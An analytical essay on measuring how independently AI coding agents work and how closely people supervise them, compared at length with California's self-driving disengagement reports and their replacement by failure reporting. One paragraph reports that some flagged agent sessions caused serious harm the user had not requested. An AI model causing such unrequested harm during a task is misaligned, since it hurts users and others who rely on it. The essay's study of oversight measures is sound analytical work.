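Anthropic describes the autonomy of agents in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. These three can influence each other. A user who finds that a new model makes fewer mistakes may turn on auto-approval and then give it harder tasks, which lead to more questions.

The same three influences affect how long an agent works between stops. Claude Code's median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and infers that better models weren't the only cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the new users and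 a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the decline.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from an analytics company's customers, found more of a jump. After the release of the model Opus 4.7, the longest 0.1% of turns rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90. But an agent isn't necessarily working independently throughout a long turn. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software tests to finish, and another checked something every ten minutes.

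Jellyfish Research also reports that 83% of turns in the longest tenth had low supervision, compared with 9% of other turns. Much of this difference follows from its definition of supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a person is actively involved. One minute of a person's time is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute turn. The records also don't show whether a person interrupted the agent or gave it more context.

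Comparing products is also difficult. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents and accepted by projects in May and June 2026. It found a recorded human reviewer for 87.5% of those by Cursor's agent, 78.3% by GitHub Copilot, 38.7% by Codex and 33.3% by Claude Code. These figures come from an outside observer, unlike the companies' own, but they don't show that Claude Code needs the least review.

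Projects with strict review rules may favor different agents from projects run by one person. The sample covers at least six agents, so it averages fewer than 40 pull requests per agent. When GitHub shows no reviewer, the person running the agent may still have checked the code before submitting it. A figure for accepted changes also leaves out the work that reviewers rejected.

Even within one product, users choose their own settings. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may prevent more harm, but people might also choose manual approval when they expect the work to be risky. Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but teams that adopt new features early may already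 have been more productive.

In August, auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team users, while Enterprise and API users still had to turn it on themselves, with their own switch planned for the following month. Anthropic could estimate the effect of the default by comparing how interventions changed in the two groups over those weeks, provided that nothing else affected one group more than the other. Comparing two agent designs in use would require assigning them at random to similar users with the same permission settings, then counting approvals, questions and interruptions separately for each design. The companies have published no comparison of that kind alongside these figures.

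## Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California kept a public count of interventions in self-driving cars for more than a decade. Rules dating from 2014 required companies testing the cars on public roads to report "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). These were occasions when the car or a person switched off the automation because of a failure or a safety concern. The state set the definition, the form and the reporting period, whereas software companies choose which intervention figures to publish. The figures were still hard to compare, and the DMV stopped requiring them in 2026.

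### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a "failure of the autonomous technology" was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For a car without a driver, the definition covered any deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

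For each disengagement, the company had to report:

- the type of road, such as a freeway, a street or a parking facility,
- whether a driver was on board,
- the cause, in plain language,
- who or what initiated it (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger).

Each company also had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. After a company's first report, every report covered the period from December 1 to November 30, so companies couldn't report only their best months.

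The last reports cover more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they exclude miles driven on private roads, in other states, in simulations or under a deployment permit, which a company needs to move beyond testing.

### Miles per disengagement

The regulation asked for counts and distances, not a score. Readers could calculate one by dividing:

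miles per disengagement = miles driven in autonomous mode / number of disengagements.

Bosch was one of the seven companies required to file the first reports, due in January 2016. ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016) lists 625 disengagements in 942 miles for Bosch's two cars, which is about 1.5 miles per disengagement.

Disengagement counts need to be divided by distance because the amount of testing changed so much. In one reporting cycle, the DMV received 48 reports covering about 2.05 million miles, up from about 500,000 miles in the previous cycle. If the rate of disengagement had stayed the same, the count would have roughly quadrupled.

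Miles per disengagement is an unreliable measure when disengagements are rare. A car that drives 40,000 miles with four disengagements averages 10,000 miles per disengagement. But if disengagements occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 3,900 to 36,700 miles. If a company reports no disengagements, the ratio is undefined, however far its cars drove.

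### Why rankings were disputed

The DMV says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Navigant, called them "effectively meaningless" in *California DMV self driving car disengagement report data*, a copy of a 2020 article from The Verge. His reasons were that companies had a lot of discretion over when to disengage and that they tested in different environments.

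The legal definition left room for discretion because someone had to decide whether safety had required a takeover. Even the California DMV described the rule in two ways. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed a stricter rule that would include takeovers a company later judged unnecessary based on a simulation, which suggests that companies could leave these out under the old rule. A year later, its *Final Statement of Reasons* said the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

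The two readings can produce very different scores. Suppose a fleet drives 50,000 miles with 40 takeovers, and safety clearly required only ten of them. The broad reading gives 1,250 miles per disengagement and the narrow one gives 5,000. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* warns that readers were "essentially at the mercy of what companies choose to report".

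Driving on easy roads also raised a company's miles per disengagement. If identical cars average 10,000 miles per disengagement on freeways and 500 on city streets, a company that drives 100,000 miles only on freeways would report about 10 disengagements, while one that drives the same distance only on city streets would report about 200.

| | Freeway miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
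|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly freeway | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 20 = 29 | about 3,450 |
| Mostly city | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 + 180 = 181 | about 550 |

The first company scores six times higher with the same car. Readers couldn't use the required data to correct for this, because companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove.

Excluding deployed cars from the reports could make an improving company look worse. Suppose that in its first year a company drives 100,000 easy miles with five disengagements and 20,000 hard miles with 20, an average of 4,800 miles per disengagement. The next year, its cars on the easy roads move to a deployment permit and drop out of the reports, while its cars on the hard roads drive the same distance as before with only ten disengagements. Its published average falls to 2,000 miles, although its cars now go twice as far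 between disengagements on the hard roads.

### Caution and the incentive to intervene less

Some takeovers reflected the driver's discomfort more than the car's performance. Consumer Watchdog's *Testing Reports Reveal Driverless Cars Still Need Humans At The Helm* describes data from 11 companies in which drivers took control because of a glitch or because they "felt uncomfortable". The companies similarly argued to the DMV that many disengagements were discretionary or routine, particularly in tests with a driver on board.

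In a hypothetical example, two companies test identical cars over 10,000 miles, and each car makes ten errors that will cause a crash unless the driver acts.

| | Cautious driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 10 | 8 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 40 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 200 | 1,250 |

The company with the slow driver ranks far higher, although its testing is more dangerous. If investors or journalists rank companies by this number, they give companies a reason to tell drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

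This argument about incentives doesn't prove that any company gave such an instruction. The reports couldn't show whether any did, because they didn't record takeovers that drivers decided against. A company could also avoid disengagements by not driving. One person quoted in the Verge article said that someone who wanted only "easy legitimacy for prospective investors" could register in California and "never test".

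### The case for the reports

Despite these problems, the reports gave outsiders information that companies might not have volunteered. *California DMV self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a copy of another Verge article, says companies' leeway could make the data misleading but calls the reports the public's "best glimpse" of testing on public roads.

The first reports also informed the debate over whether self-driving cars should require a human driver. According to an article on Consumer Watchdog's site, the DMV had proposed that every self-driving car should have a licensed driver ready to take over, while Google planned cars without steering wheels. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used disengagement reports to argue that human drivers were still necessary. That argument doesn't depend on a precise ranking, because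 it requires only evidence that test drivers still had to step in.

As late as April 2025, the DMV wanted more of this data. It said the reports could show which driving conditions the automation handled poorly, and that it used them to discuss fixes with companies. It proposed monthly reports with standard categories, which would have separated faults the car detected from takeovers the driver chose to make. Companies could have left out only disengagements they expected, either in a planned test or at the edge of the area where the car was designed to operate.

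### What replaced the count

The California DMV reversed its position within eight months. The companies were "collectively opposed" to expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (December 2025) replaced disengagement reporting with system failure reporting. The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, according to *USA*, a summary of the regulation by the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

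Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that hold testing permits now report several things separately:

- **System failures.** With a test driver on board, the company reports each takeover made in response to a malfunction that prevents the automation from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations.** For driverless cars, it reports incidents in which the car gets stuck, including how long it was stopped, what got it moving and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
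- **Hard braking.** It reports braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that slows the car by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.
- **Miles and collisions.** It reports each car's autonomous miles every month, and provides the state with the crash reports it files under a federal order.

Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law. The company must pass each notice on to the DMV. A notice begins with an officer's judgment, unlike a disengagement, which begins with a company's judgment of its own car.

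The monthly reports on failures, immobilizations, braking and miles became mandatory on August 26, 2026, which was 120 days after the rules took effect. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so there seems to be a gap of almost nine months between the two series. The new series is still too short to show a trend.

The new definition removes routine takeovers from the count, but companies still have discretion. If a driver takes over because the car is drifting toward a cyclist, the company has to decide whether the car malfunctioned or the driver was being careful. Once it recognizes a failure, it must report the incident even if a simulation predicted no crash. The DMV can check doubtful cases by asking for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event.

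The California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This may give companies more reason to classify incidents favorably.

Companies still don't have to divide their miles by type of road in the new reports. Hard braking counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, but the mileage total includes slower streets. A company that tests mostly on slow streets will therefore have few reportable braking events per mile, however abruptly its cars brake.

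### Do disengagements predict crashes?

The DMV based its decision on what the count included. It accepted the companies' argument that, among disengagements, system failures and immobilizations, disengagements had "the least direct nexus with safety." This argument is a reasonable objection to treating every takeover as a failure, but it isn't a statistical test of whether disengagements predict crashes.

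Such a test would be difficult while a driver is on board, because a successful takeover prevents the crash that the car's error would have caused. In the invented example, the company with more disengagements had fewer crashes, even though the cars were equally good. A better test would compare a car's disengagement rate during supervised testing with its crash rate on the same roads once it ran without a driver. The old reports can't be used to calculate that disengagement rate, because they didn't give miles by road.

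The DMV cited research when it proposed the braking reports, but much of it concerned human drivers. American Family Insurance found that drivers who braked hard more often were more likely to have an accident. Mao and colleagues (2021) found that a braking threshold of 0.47 g, or about 4.6 m/s², was best for identifying problematic drivers.

These findings may not apply to automated cars. Hard braking often means a person reacted late, but an automated car might brake hard because it correctly detected a child running into the road. The DMV narrowed its braking rule after companies objected, partly to avoid counting "benign safety maneuvers". Hard braking is a plausible measure, but the human studies don't establish that it predicts crashes by automated cars.

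### Lessons for software agents

A test driver taking over a car is more like a user interrupting a coding agent than a user clicking on an approval prompt, because takeovers and interruptions both depend on how closely the person is watching. The objections to miles per disengagement therefore also apply to published interruption rates for deployed agents.

To avoid a gap like the missing road mileage, a software company that sorts interventions by type of task also needs to report how many tasks of each type its agents attempted. If it reports only that most interventions happened during debugging, readers can't tell whether agents need more help with debugging or users simply do more of it.

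Counting interventions per session creates an additional problem for software agents, because a session has no fixed length. Disengagement reports use miles, which are the same length for every company, even if some are harder to drive.

Benchmarks avoid much of this because they can give every agent the same tasks and a fixed rule for when to ask. Researchers can also score the same runs under two rules, as Kolluri and colleagues appear to have done. Nobody can replay the same traffic on a public road with a more cautious driver, and a simulation can only estimate what would have happened. A benchmark can also let an agent continue after a mistake, since the payments and emails are simulated. A test driver has to prevent the crash, so they never learn for certain whether the car would have recovered.

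A test driver has to notice a problem while the car is moving, and a late takeover may be useless, whereas a slow response to an AI agent's approval prompt only delays the work. California's reports also contain no evidence on how often people approve the wrong action.
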